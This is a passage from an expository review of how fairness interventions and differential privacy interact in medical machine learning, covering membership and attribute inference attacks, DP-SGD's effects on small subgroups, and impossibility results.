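| Accuracy of a standard membership attack | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Members found by a likelihood-ratio attack, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Both standard attacks worked less well on the fair model. Tian's team explains that the intervention lowered the model's confidence on most of its training pictures, so their scores looked more like those of pictures it had never seen. Attacking a classifier with two possible answers is harder still. Its two probabilities add up to 100%, so either one determines the other, and an attack can do little more than set a threshold on one of them.

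The fair model was also more accurate on new pictures, which were split equally between the sexes. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, the constraint widened the gap in performance between training and new data for the smallest subgroup. Here the intervention seems to have helped the model learn general patterns in both groups, which makes memorising less necessary. The benefit varied between datasets. The standard attack's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 52.6% on a second collection of faces, but only from 63.6% to 63.3% on a third.

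The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Tian's figures are averages over whole datasets. When Chang and Shokri's four subgroups are weighted by size, the constraint raised average attack accuracy from 52.7% to 52.8%. That average would not have shown the increase in the smallest subgroup. So the face experiments show that a fairness method need not increase leakage overall, but they can't rule out that it increases leakage for a few people.

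### Comparing the fair model with the old one

The last column of the table describes a new attack. Tian and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to see a model before and after its owner makes it fairer. The attacker could keep querying an online service as it changes, or report the model's bias to force an update.

The attack works because making the model fairer shifts the scores of training records much more than the scores of other records. Suppose the old readmission model gives two patients each a 90% chance of returning, and the fairer version gives the first 75% and the second 89%. An attacker can't tell them apart using the old model alone, but the larger shift suggests that the first patient was in the training data. In the likelihood-ratio version, the attacker fits a joint distribution to each pair of old and new scores instead of fitting a distribution to a single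 score.

How much an attacker gains from seeing both models depends on which single model is the baseline. Seeing both raised the standard attack's accuracy well above its 53.2% on the fair model, but only 0.8 percentage points above its accuracy on the biased model, so an attacker who already had the biased model learned little more on average from the fair one. With a different network, ResNet18, the gain over the biased model was 4.9 points. When the training data had three pictures of one sex for every picture of the other, there was no gain (58.3% with both models, 58.7% with the biased one). In the main experiment, however, seeing both models doubled the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

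Tian's team found that the attack improved as the difference in fairness between the two models grew. This suggests that the fairness correction itself contributes to the leak, although any second model trained on the same records might give an attacker some extra information. The team also tried resampling, reweighting, adversarial training and explicit constraints. Each made standard attacks weaker and the combined attack stronger. Adversarial training and explicit constraints had the largest effects on both kinds of attack.

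This is a practical problem for shared medical models, because a hospital can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If the five hospitals release a corrected readmission model next year, anyone who kept the first one will have both models. The team suggests giving outsiders only the fair model's outputs, rounding the probabilities or publishing only the final label. It acknowledges that doctors may need the probability to choose a treatment, and that organisations often have to keep old versions for audits. Training with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.85 reduced the combined attack's accuracy from 60.6% to 53.4%.

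### Five fairness methods compared

In July 2026, Suleymanov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They used Chang and Shokri's artificial data and six public datasets, which they paired with protected traits to make ten variants. The only health dataset, from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, had 15,830 people and 138 features. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks, applied five fairness methods, and used three attacks to measure each subgroup's membership risk.

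| Method | What it does | Effect on membership risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome | Small decreases, fairly stable |
| Synthetic records | Adds artificial records to balance outcomes between groups | Decreases on bank and criminal-justice data, no consistent effect elsewhere |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they reveal less about a person's group | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
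| Reductions | Trains under a constraint, as Chang and Shokri did | Largest decreases in random forests, poor results in single trees and neural networks |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts the predictions after training | Close to guessing |

The fourth row suggests that Chang and Shokri's finding depends on the type of model. They used reductions with single trees and small neural networks, and the method also did badly with both here. With random forests, it gave the strongest protection. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but a forest of 100 deep trees may already fit nearly every training record, so that a fairness constraint adds little memorisation.

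The method in the last row changes accuracy unpredictably, even though it appears to improve privacy with no drawback. On the artificial data, the accuracy of decision trees fell from 34% to 5% for the smallest subgroup and from 88% to 5% for majority records with the same outcome. On the medical survey, no subgroup's accuracy fell by more than about one percentage point, and accuracy for the subgroup the tree predicted worst rose from 35% to 43%. Across all the datasets, though, the method did not reliably make predictions fairer.

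Most of this would not show in whole-dataset accuracy alone. For the methods that act before or during training, that accuracy stayed within one to three percentage points of the original, while accuracy in individual subgroups moved by up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed with every method the team used, even those that reduced the risk.

### Why reweighting can push the risk either way

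Reweighting is a good example of why the direction is hard to predict. It multiplies record i's loss by a weight wᵢ. Suleymanov's team shows that the record's influence on the trained parameters then becomes, with the sign convention used earlier,

θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ −(wᵢ/n) H_w⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where H_w is the weighted curvature. A larger weight makes the record pull harder, but it also makes similar records hold the parameters more firmly.

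The two effects cancel if the relevant parameters depend only on the subgroup's own records and all of those records have the same weight. Suppose the readmission model estimates a separate rate for patients with the blood disorder. Counting each of the 50 patients 40 times leaves the estimate at 40%, and each patient still supplies one-fiftieth of the evidence.

The effects don't cancel when the subgroup shares its parameters with everyone else. Suppose instead that the model has one readmission rate for all 10,000 patients. Counting each patient with the disorder 40 times has these consequences:

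| | Equal weights | Disorder counted 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted readmission rate | 20.1% | 23.3% |
| Change in score from one readmitted patient with the disorder | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| Attack AUC for that patient | 0.506 | 0.56 |

The prediction moves a little closer to the true 40% for the disorder, and each of the 50 patients has about 29 times as much influence on the score. The AUC rises less steeply because the score also varies more with who else is in the data.

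A third effect reduces the risk to patients. For the usual loss function, a record's pull on the score is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome. If the old model gave a readmitted patient a 50% chance of returning, the difference is 0.5. If reweighting helps the model learn a pattern that raises this chance to 80%, the difference falls to 0.2 and the record's pull falls by more than half. Suleymanov and colleagues think this effect usually dominates, since reweighting often lowered the risk for minority groups in their experiments.

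Adding synthetic records involves a similar balance. Fifty good synthetic patients with the disorder would halve each real patient's share of the evidence. But if the synthetic records are close copies of real ones, they add little independent information and give the real patients little protection.

### Revealing a person's group

An attacker might want to know which group a person belongs to, rather than test for membership. A fairness constraint can make the group harder to infer, because it limits how much a model's predictions may differ between groups.

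Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) explain in *DIKAIOS* that under statistical parity, a prediction reveals nothing about a patient's group because it is independent of the group. Equalized odds is weaker because it requires this independence only among people with the same outcome. In the earlier readmission example, Model A flags 24% of patients with the disorder and 24% of those without it, so 0.5% of flagged patients have the disorder, the same share as in the whole population. Model B satisfies equalized odds, and 0.79% of the patients it flags have the disorder, compared with 0.41% of those it doesn't flag. Model B leaks slightly more about the diagnosis because it is better at identifying patients who will be readmitted.

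Real fairness methods only approximate these conditions. Aalmoes and colleagues built an audit tool that guesses sex or race from a model's output. An ordinary attack uses a cut-off of 50%, which can make a leaky model look safe when one group dominates. On census data that were 90% white, that attack did no better than chance at guessing race, but one of their adjusted cut-offs raised its balanced accuracy to 60%. On the medical expenditure survey, the attack with the same adjustment reached 59% for race and 55% for sex before the team applied any fairness method. They then tested reductions and adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that predicts the group. The remaining risk varied greatly with the groups' proportions in the data, so a hospital can't assume that either method hides its patients' traits.

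In the smiling experiment, making the model fairer kept its output from revealing a person's sex but hardly changed what its internal features revealed. Tian and colleagues guessed sex correctly 56.5% of the time from the biased model's output and 47.5% of the time from the fair model's, which is about what chance would give. Using the internal features, they guessed correctly 83.4% of the time with the biased model and 82.9% with the fair one. An attacker who downloads the model can read those features, so fair predictions offer little protection against that attacker.

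Access to both models raised the accuracy of guessing a person's group from outputs alone to 75.2%, a far larger gain than for guessing membership in the training data. A fairness update tends to move the two groups' scores in opposite directions, so the direction in which a person's score moves indicates their group. If the hospitals corrected the readmission model for the blood disorder, a patient whose predicted risk then doubled would probably have the disorder, even if no hospital had used their record in training.

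A public statement that a model is fair can also help an attacker. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who tries to recover a protected trait for every person in the training data. The attacker first guesses each person's trait from the rest of their record, then changes the least certain guesses until the model appears as fair as its owner claims.

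Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 patients, and the attacker guesses each patient's sex. If the guesses were right, the model would have flagged 20 of 50 women (40%) and 10 of 50 men (20%). If the hospital has announced that the two rates are equal, some of the guesses must be wrong. Relabelling seven of the flagged "women" as men brings the rates to 30.2% for women and 29.8% for men. An algorithm chooses which guesses to change so that the changes conflict as little as possible with the attacker's confidence in the original guesses.

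Ferry's team tested this on three datasets, with these results for one of its two attackers and a post-processing method:

| Data and hidden trait | First guess | Knowing that statistical parity holds | Knowing that equalized odds holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 80.8% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Income in Texas, race | 69.0% | 75.6% | 73.7% |
| Public health insurance in Texas, age | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.2% |

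The gain was nearly seven percentage points for race but close to nothing for the insurance data under equalized odds. The attacker also needs every other column of the training data, the model's prediction for each person, and a separate set of similar people whose traits are known. Few outsiders would have all of that for hospital records, but someone inside a hospital might if a colleague had removed only the race column before sharing the data.

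Keeping the fairness result secret would not fully prevent the attack, because the attacker can estimate the result. Differential privacy would not prevent the attack either, because the correction relies on a statistic about whole groups.

### When fairness costs privacy

A fairness constraint can make a model memorise only if the model has enough capacity to do so. Chang and Shokri varied the maximum depth of the decision trees for the law students grouped by race. Deeper trees can make finer distinctions between people.

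| Maximum depth | Attack accuracy without the constraint | With the constraint | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 71.1% | 81.8% | 10.7 |
| 15 | 87.4% | 95.5% | 8.1 |

The shallow trees could not fit the hard cases, so the constraint made them fairer mainly by lowering accuracy for the other racial group with the same outcome. That group's accuracy on new students fell from 33.4% to 13.3%, while the exposed subgroup's rose from 9.2% to 13.1%. The deepest trees leaked most in total, but the constraint increased their leakage slightly less than it did at a depth of 10, perhaps because they had already memorised much of the subgroup before the constraint applied.

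On the artificial data, the fairness correction added more privacy risk when the worst-predicted subgroup was smaller and when the original model was more unfair to it. The groups that most needed the correction therefore had the largest increase in risk. The risk fell when the whole training set grew with its proportions unchanged, so finding more patients with the blood disorder would help, while reweighting the same 50 may not.

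Who is worse off when a model is made fairer depends on the method. Forcing a flexible model to fit a few hard records can expose the people in them. Adjusting predictions after training protects those people from an attacker who sees only the outputs, but often makes predictions less accurate for other patients. Methods that help the model learn patterns that also hold for new patients can improve both fairness and privacy, as the face experiments suggest. Even then, an attacker who has kept the previous version of the model may learn more than one who sees only the new version.

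Almost none of this evidence comes from clinical records. The medical expenditure survey used in two of the studies covers people's use of health services, and Ferry's insurance data come from a general population survey. Neither contains laboratory results, scans or hospital notes. The nearest clinical evidence is Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray experiment, which reduced some bias without changing average leakage but did not use a fairness constraint in training. To test the question directly, researchers could train the hundreds of models in Knolle's audit again with such a constraint and compare each patient's exposure and the error rates for new patients in the same subgroup.

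## Does private training cost small groups more accuracy?

Differential privacy protects patients by limiting how much a model can learn from any one record. The readmission model has few records of patients with the blood disorder, and private training reduces how much it can learn from each one.

The usual method, DP-SGD, repeats five steps, often thousands of times. Mohammadi and colleagues set them out roughly like this:

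1. Draw a random batch of records from the training data.
2. For each record i, compute its gradient gᵢ, the record's pull on each of the model's parameters.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a limit C, shrink it to that limit: g̃ᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every parameter, and divide by the batch size B: ĝ = (1/B) × (Σ g̃ᵢ + noise).
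5. Move the parameters a small step against the result: θ ← θ − ηĝ, where η sets the size of the step.

(Their formula adds the noise after dividing by B. The standard algorithm adds it before, as here.)

After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C can hide any one record's contribution. Software called a privacy accountant calculates epsilon from the number of steps, the share of records in each batch and σ.

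### How clipping and noise affect a small group

A record has a large gradient when the model predicts it badly, which happens most with kinds of patient the model has rarely seen. Clipping at 1 cuts a gradient of length 5 to a fifth of its size but leaves a gradient of length 0.4 alone. Suppose that in one batch, two patients with the blood disorder pull a parameter up by 5 each, while twenty other patients pull it down by 0.4 each:

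| | Two patients with the disorder | Twenty other patients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | +10 | −8 | +2 |
| After clipping at 1 | +2 | −8 | −6 |

The parameter would move in the direction that helps the two patients, but clipping makes it move the other way. Longer training wouldn't correct this, because clipping distorts similar batches in the same direction.

Noise can also obscure a small group's effect on the model. Suppose each batch contains 400 of the 10,000 records, including an average of two patients with the disorder, and only those two affect a parameter specific to the disorder. With C and σ both set to 1, they can move the sum for that parameter by at most 2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If 200 patients in the batch affect a parameter, they can move its sum by up to 200 against the same noise. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, but each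 step weakens the privacy guarantee, so longer training requires more noise per step to maintain the same guarantee.

Suleymanov and colleagues offer a rough rule that the signal a model learns from a subgroup grows with the square root of the subgroup's size, while the noise stays the same. By that rule, the signal from the other 9,950 patients is about 14 times as strong as the signal from the 50.

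Both problems arise only when accurate predictions for a small group depend on learning something specific to that group. If pneumonia looks much the same in everybody, the model can learn most of what it needs for the two patients from the other 398 in the batch.

### Early evidence of unequal losses

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. They compared private and ordinary neural networks on several tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. When classifying faces by gender, the private network was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than in the ordinary network. They attributed the accuracy loss to both clipping and noise, which they said affect complex subgroups as well as small ones.

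In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) used hospital data to train private models to read chest X-rays and to predict deaths from patients' time-series records. The private models were much less accurate than non-private ones, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions.

To judge such results, one has to separate the harm done by privacy from the bias that was there before. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a definition by Esipova and colleagues that does this. For a subgroup k, the cost of privacy is

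π_k = accuracy without privacy − average accuracy with privacy,

and private training is unfair to the extent that π_k differs between subgroups. A subgroup can therefore have the worst predictions both before and after without private training having treated it unfairly.

### A large X-ray collection where the smallest group lost least

The best-known medical evidence on the other side comes from Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*. They used 193,311 radiologist-labelled chest X-rays of 45,016 patients from a German university hospital. They trained a fairly small network, pretrained on a public collection of X-rays, to recognise eight findings. Its diagnostic AUC was 89.7% without private training, 87.4% at an epsilon of 7.89 and 83.1% at 0.29.

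The journal version, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, breaks these figures down by sex and age. Subtracting the private results from the ordinary ones gives the cost of privacy for each subgroup:

| | Training images | AUC without privacy | Points lost, epsilon 7.89 | Points lost, epsilon 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
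| Women | 52,843 | 90.1% | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6% | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7% | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2% | 2.7 | 6.9 |

Patients under 30 were by far the smallest age group but lost the least accuracy. A batch of 128 images contained only about four of theirs, compared with about 41 from patients in their seventies. If group size were all that mattered, the noise should have reduced their accuracy the most. Tayebi Arasteh's team suggests that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients can cooperate better during imaging and have fewer other conditions. The network could probably also apply much of what it had learned from older patients to younger ones.

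The team concluded that private training largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex. The table supports this for sex, but for age the conclusion depends on the measure. The team compared the share of correct predictions in each group with the share in the rest, which it calls statistical parity, although that term usually means something else. By this measure, patients over 70 stayed roughly one to three percentage points behind as privacy grew stronger. But the AUC gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 3.5 points without privacy and between 4.0 and 5.2 points at every private setting. Some of that increase may be chance, since the test data included only 1,165 images of patients under 30.

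For the eight findings, too, how hard a finding was to recognise seemed to matter more than how many examples there were. Congestion and fluid around the right lung each appeared in 3,275 test images, but at an epsilon of 7.89, the AUC dropped by 3.8 points for congestion and 1.6 for fluid. Across all eight findings, the drop was unrelated to the number of examples (a correlation of 0.06), and findings that the ordinary network recognised well tended to lose less (0.44). With only eight findings, however, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance.

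The team's second dataset was much smaller, with 1,625 abdominal CT scans, 867 of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. Although the network had no prior training, it did almost as well at an epsilon of 8 as without privacy protection, but its AUC fell from nearly 100% to 95.6% at an epsilon of 1.06. At that level and below, it began to do worse for older patients. The team attributes this to the small dataset, the lack of prior training and the higher share of older people among the cancer patients than in the comparison group.

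None of these subgroups was as rare as the patients with the blood disorder. Even the under-30s had more than 4,000 training images. The study is good evidence that private training doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy for a moderately small group with easy cases, but it doesn't test the effect on a group of 50 people with an unusual illness.

### Starting from a network that already knows X-rays

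Pretraining, or training a network on other data first, leaves it less to learn from the private records. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured how much this helps. They trained the same network from five starting points, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. The table shows the average diagnostic AUC over the five collections.

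| Starting point | Without privacy | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Web images, without labels (DINOv3) | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Other chest X-rays, with labels | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Other chest X-rays, with labels and differential privacy | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |

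The choice among the four pretrained networks matters little when a hospital trains without privacy, but a great deal when it trains with privacy. At an epsilon of 1, the network pretrained on labelled X-rays scored 15 points higher than the one pretrained on photographs. Relaxing epsilon from 1 to 9 raised the X-ray network's score by only one point. A network that started from random parameters learned almost nothing under private training, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing.

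The benefit of pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs was largest where private data were scarcest. On a Vietnamese collection with 12,000 training images, it added 31 points at an epsilon of 1. On the four larger collections, it added 10 to 15 points.

The study also compared results by sex and by three age bands. When training was private, X-ray pretraining gave the best result for whichever of these groups fared worst. In the 2024 study, pretraining also appeared mainly to help under-represented groups when training was private. A better result for the worst-off group is a gain, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between groups, because the others may improve just as much.

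The pretraining X-rays came from patients of a Boston hospital, and ordinary pretraining gives those patients no privacy guarantee. Protecting them as well lowers AUC by about five points, as the last row of the table shows. The result was still better than that of any network pretrained without patient data at an epsilon of 1. If the pretraining data contains nobody with the blood disorder, the network still has to learn about the disorder from the 50.

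### Datasets where some groups' accuracy collapsed

Few researchers check which groups lose accuracy under private training. Of the 74 studies of private medical deep learning that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, only five examined fairness, and only three of those, all led by Tayebi Arasteh, did so at several levels of epsilon. Most of the five looked only at age and sex, and the review found almost no studies that combined a fairness method with differential privacy.

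Chest X-rays seem to be an unusually favourable case for private training, judging by the accuracy figures in the review. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and to 43% at an epsilon of 3. A speech disorder classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% at an epsilon of 0.9, and the loss was disproportionate for some age groups. Small datasets and varied inputs make the noise added during training harder to overcome.

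Outside imaging, results vary by dataset. In *FAIRPLAI*, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained private models on five public datasets, including an HIV drug trial and a survey of diabetes risk, and measured the difference between groups in the share of people a model flags. In data on criminal defendants, the difference was 24 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.1 and 7 at an epsilon of 10. It stayed low in the diabetes data and varied without a pattern in the HIV data. These findings are weak evidence about unequal losses of accuracy, because a model can flag equal shares of two groups and still be far less accurate for one. The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for its fair and private model on income data, 82% in one place and 51% in another.

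Suleymanov and colleagues report accuracy for each subgroup, and some subgroups lost a lot of it. They divided each dataset by a protected trait and by outcome, calling one group "privileged" and one outcome "favourable". The privileged group is the majority in the artificial data and white people in the medical expenditure survey. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they switched to private training without any fairness method.

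| | Unprivileged, unfavourable | Privileged, unfavourable | Unprivileged, favourable | Privileged, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, private random forest | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Medical expenditure survey, DP-SGD at epsilon 8 | +2.3 | +9.5 | −27.1 | −48.8 |

The first row shows the pattern the theory predicts. The subgroup that lost 25 points makes up only 2% of the artificial data, and majority records with the same outcome lost almost nothing.

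The second row has a different explanation. The private network must have predicted the unfavourable outcome for nearly everyone, because accuracy for people with the favourable outcome fell below 5% in both racial groups while accuracy for everyone else rose. White people lost more accuracy than others, so the loss depended on outcome and not on racial disadvantage. In medicine, such a failure could be dangerous if the network stopped predicting the illness it was meant to find.

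Ordinary fairness measures would miss this problem. A readmission model that never flags anyone satisfies equalized odds perfectly, because its false positive and false negative rates are the same in every subgroup. It is also about 80% accurate, because 80% of patients are not readmitted. Suleymanov's team found that most of the fairness measures it used improved under differential privacy, often only because the better-served groups had lost accuracy.

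Adding a fairness method did not reliably help. In the data on criminal defendants, private random forests lost 30 and 37 points in the two subgroups with the favourable outcome. They lost 54 and 43 points with the reductions method, which trains under a fairness constraint. Reweighing tended to preserve accuracy for people with the unfavourable outcome. The team didn't pretrain its models, and its datasets had between 1,000 and about 30,000 records, so its private models lacked two of the X-ray networks' advantages.

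### Clipping less for small groups

Researchers have looked for ways to spread the accuracy loss more evenly since at least *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). One idea is to clip small groups' gradients less. In the earlier batch, the hospitals could raise the limit to 5 for patients with the blood disorder. Those patients' two gradients would then keep their full size, and the sum would return to +2, the direction that helps them.

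Raising the clipping limit to 5 for some patients removes the distortion from clipping, but it also requires more noise, because the noise has to hide the largest contribution that any record can make. Its standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, which is enough to obscure a sum of +2. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor also removes the distortion and restores the balance between the groups, but it makes the total smaller relative to the noise.

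If the hospitals instead kept the noise at 1, the patients with the disorder would have much weaker protection than everyone else, with an epsilon roughly five times as large. Drawing their records more often than other patients' would have a similar effect. Group-aware training can therefore improve accuracy for a small group, but it may weaken that group's privacy. It also requires the hospitals to know who belongs to the group.

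More patients would help with both problems. With 500 patients who have the disorder instead of 50, a batch of the same size would contain about 20 of them, and their combined pull could reach 20, compared with noise of 1. Each patient would also make up a smaller share of the evidence about the group. But for a rare disease, the other 450 patients may not exist, or may be at hospitals that don't take part.

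### Making synthetic patients

Hospitals might train a generator on real patient records and share the artificial records it produces. If the generator satisfies differential privacy, any model trained only on its output does too. However, the generator may not reproduce small groups at all.

In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested this for diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They inserted an artificial mark, such as a grey disc or a patch from another scan, into a few training images, then generated thousands of new images and looked for the mark. Ideally, it would appear in images of invented patients. If it appeared only in copies of the original image, the model had memorised a patient. If it never appeared, the model had lost the feature, and could erase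 a rare disease from the data in the same way.

In one experiment, researchers marked a single chest X-ray and varied the size of the training set. For each size, they generated 30,000 images and counted those that reproduced both the mark and the original patient. The expected number of such images assumes that the generator reproduces every training image equally often.

| Training images | Copies expected | Copies found |
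|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 |

The generator copied the marked patient's X-ray when trained on little data and left out the mark when trained on more. It didn't learn to add the mark to images of new patients at any dataset size. When the researchers put the mark in more training images, the generator first showed signs of doing this with about three marked X-rays, but even with nine, only one of 50,000 generated images had the mark.

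Generators that follow text prompts behaved differently. Dombrowski and Kainz trained one on 38,493 X-rays with their written reports and put a mark in 20 images whose reports had unusual wording. When they used those reports as prompts, the mark appeared 195 times, close to the expected 200, but 180 of those images reproduced an original patient. When they instead marked images with the most ordinary reports, the mark never appeared. A mark that occurred in only one training image never appeared with any kind of prompt. An unusual description can thus lead the generator to reproduce the patient it describes.

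These generators did not use differential privacy, which would limit the copying but probably worsen the forgetting. Dombrowski and Kainz consider current private methods unsuitable for detailed medical images because they reduce image quality too much. In a heart scan study that Mohammadi and colleagues include, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 15.4 to 26.8 at an epsilon of 10 and to 29.8 at an epsilon of 1. Suleymanov and colleagues cite work by Bullwinkel and others in which private synthetic data preserved overall accuracy but often worsened fairness for minority groups.

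An inserted disc is a harder test than some real diseases, which may show several signs that a generator can learn from other patients. Even so, synthetic data can't add information about the blood disorder beyond what the 50 real records contain. It is most useful for sharing what a generator has learned about large groups.

### Does a large epsilon still protect rare patients?

The smallest accuracy losses in the X-ray study came at an epsilon of 7.89, which covers each image rather than each patient. The hospital had about four images per patient, and a patient with four images has an epsilon of about 32. The table shows the highest true-positive rate that the guarantee allows an attacker to reach against such a patient at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring delta.

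| Epsilon per image | AUC, all patients | AUC, 80 and over | Highest possible true-positive rate, four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 89.7% | 88.2% | No limit |
| 7.89 | 87.4% | 85.5% | No limit |
| 2.04 | 85.8% | 83.9% | No limit |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 83.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 81.3% | 0.32% |

The privacy settings that reduce accuracy only a little come with almost no proven protection. Giving a patient with four images a meaningful guarantee lowered AUC by five to seven points, and by slightly more for the oldest patients.

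Actual leakage can be far below the proven limit, as it was for the electrocardiograms in Knolle's study. Suleymanov and colleagues found that attacks on most subgroups did little better than guessing at an epsilon of 8. The exceptions included the smallest subgroup in the artificial data, where the model's accuracy dropped by 66 points without a fairness method and the attack's accuracy was still outside the 48% to 52% range that the team counts as safe. In the data on criminal defendants, private random forests at an epsilon of 5 lost 28 to 45 points of accuracy for white defendants with the favourable outcome, and the attack's accuracy on this group stayed outside the safe range with every fairness method. The group's true average exposure may be lower, because the attack's thresholds are set on the subgroup itself, though some individuals may be more exposed than the average.

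For a patient who is the only one of his kind, the definition of differential privacy shows how far accuracy and protection can go together. In the earlier example of the man over 80 with the blood disorder, training on his record cut the models' error rate for him from 70% to 5%. Differential privacy requires

Pr(wrong, with his record) ≥ e^(−ε) × Pr(wrong, without it),

so that improvement needs an e^ε of at least 14, or an epsilon of about 2.6. A hospital that insists on an epsilon of 1 per patient can't get the error below 26%, however good its training method. At 2.6, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could still identify him at most 1.4% of the time.

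In principle, a moderate epsilon per patient allows a model to learn from a unique record without making that record easy to recognise, but DP-SGD may learn far less from it than that epsilon allows. The man's record appears in one batch in 25, and each time clipping limits the norm of its gradient to 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or more. A hospital that wants good predictions for patients like him would do better to start from a network already trained on most of the patterns that apply to them, and then check accuracy on such patients separately at the epsilon it plans to use.

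## Can a model be exactly fair and exactly private?

The accuracy losses and leaks measured so far came from particular training methods, so a better method might avoid them. Other limits are mathematical and apply to every method. One of these restricts what "bias-free" can mean, even for a model with no privacy requirement.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

A doctor may want a flag to be equally reliable in every subgroup. Patients may also want an equal chance of a missed illness if they are ill and of a false alarm if they are healthy. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the three in one formula. Let p be the share of a subgroup with the disease, PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right), FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Then

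FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a model has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.3 in two subgroups of 1,000 patients:

| | Disease rate 10% | Disease rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 47 | 93 |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% (of 900) | 11.7% (of 800) |

The first two quantities determine the third, so once the hospital fixes them, healthy patients in the second subgroup must get more than twice as many false alarms.

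In the readmission example, model B equalised the error rates, but its flags were more reliable for patients with the blood disorder. To lower that reliability to everyone else's 67% while still catching 16 of the 20 readmissions, the model would have to flag eight of the 30 patients with the disorder who were not readmitted, instead of three. The five extra false alarms would satisfy the new criterion without helping anyone.

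Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They ask that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of disease in every subgroup, that ill patients have the same average score x in every subgroup, and that healthy patients have the same average score y. The first condition makes a subgroup's average score equal its disease rate, so

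p = p·x + (1 − p)·y.

Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning prediction is perfect. The only other exception is when the subgroups have equal disease rates. Kleinberg's team also proves that a model can approximately meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of these exceptions. So for most diseases, a hospital that promises a "bias-free" model has to specify which kind of bias it means.

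### The impossibility theorem

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on combining pure differential privacy, in which delta is 0, with equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates). If a training method satisfies the first and always produces a model that satisfies the second, the model can't be more accurate than a trivial one that gives every patient the same answer. This holds for any finite epsilon, however large.

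Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found an error in their proof and proved the result in a different way. Suppose that training on dataset D can produce a model h, and that D′ differs from D in one record. Pure differential privacy requires

Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = h].

The left side is above 0, so the right side must be too. Changing one record at a time can turn D into any other dataset, so h is a possible result for every dataset. Since the method never produces an unfair model, h must be fair on every dataset.

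Suppose that h does not give everyone the same answer. Then h gives different answers to some patient with the blood disorder and some patient without it. (If two patients with the disorder get different answers, any patient without it gets a different answer from one of them.) Say that h flags the patient with the disorder but not the one without it. Consider a dataset in which everyone with the disorder has the first patient's record, everyone else has the second patient's record, and half of each group returned to hospital. On this dataset, h flags every readmitted patient with the disorder and no readmitted patient without it. It is therefore unfair, which contradicts the previous step, so only trivial models remain.

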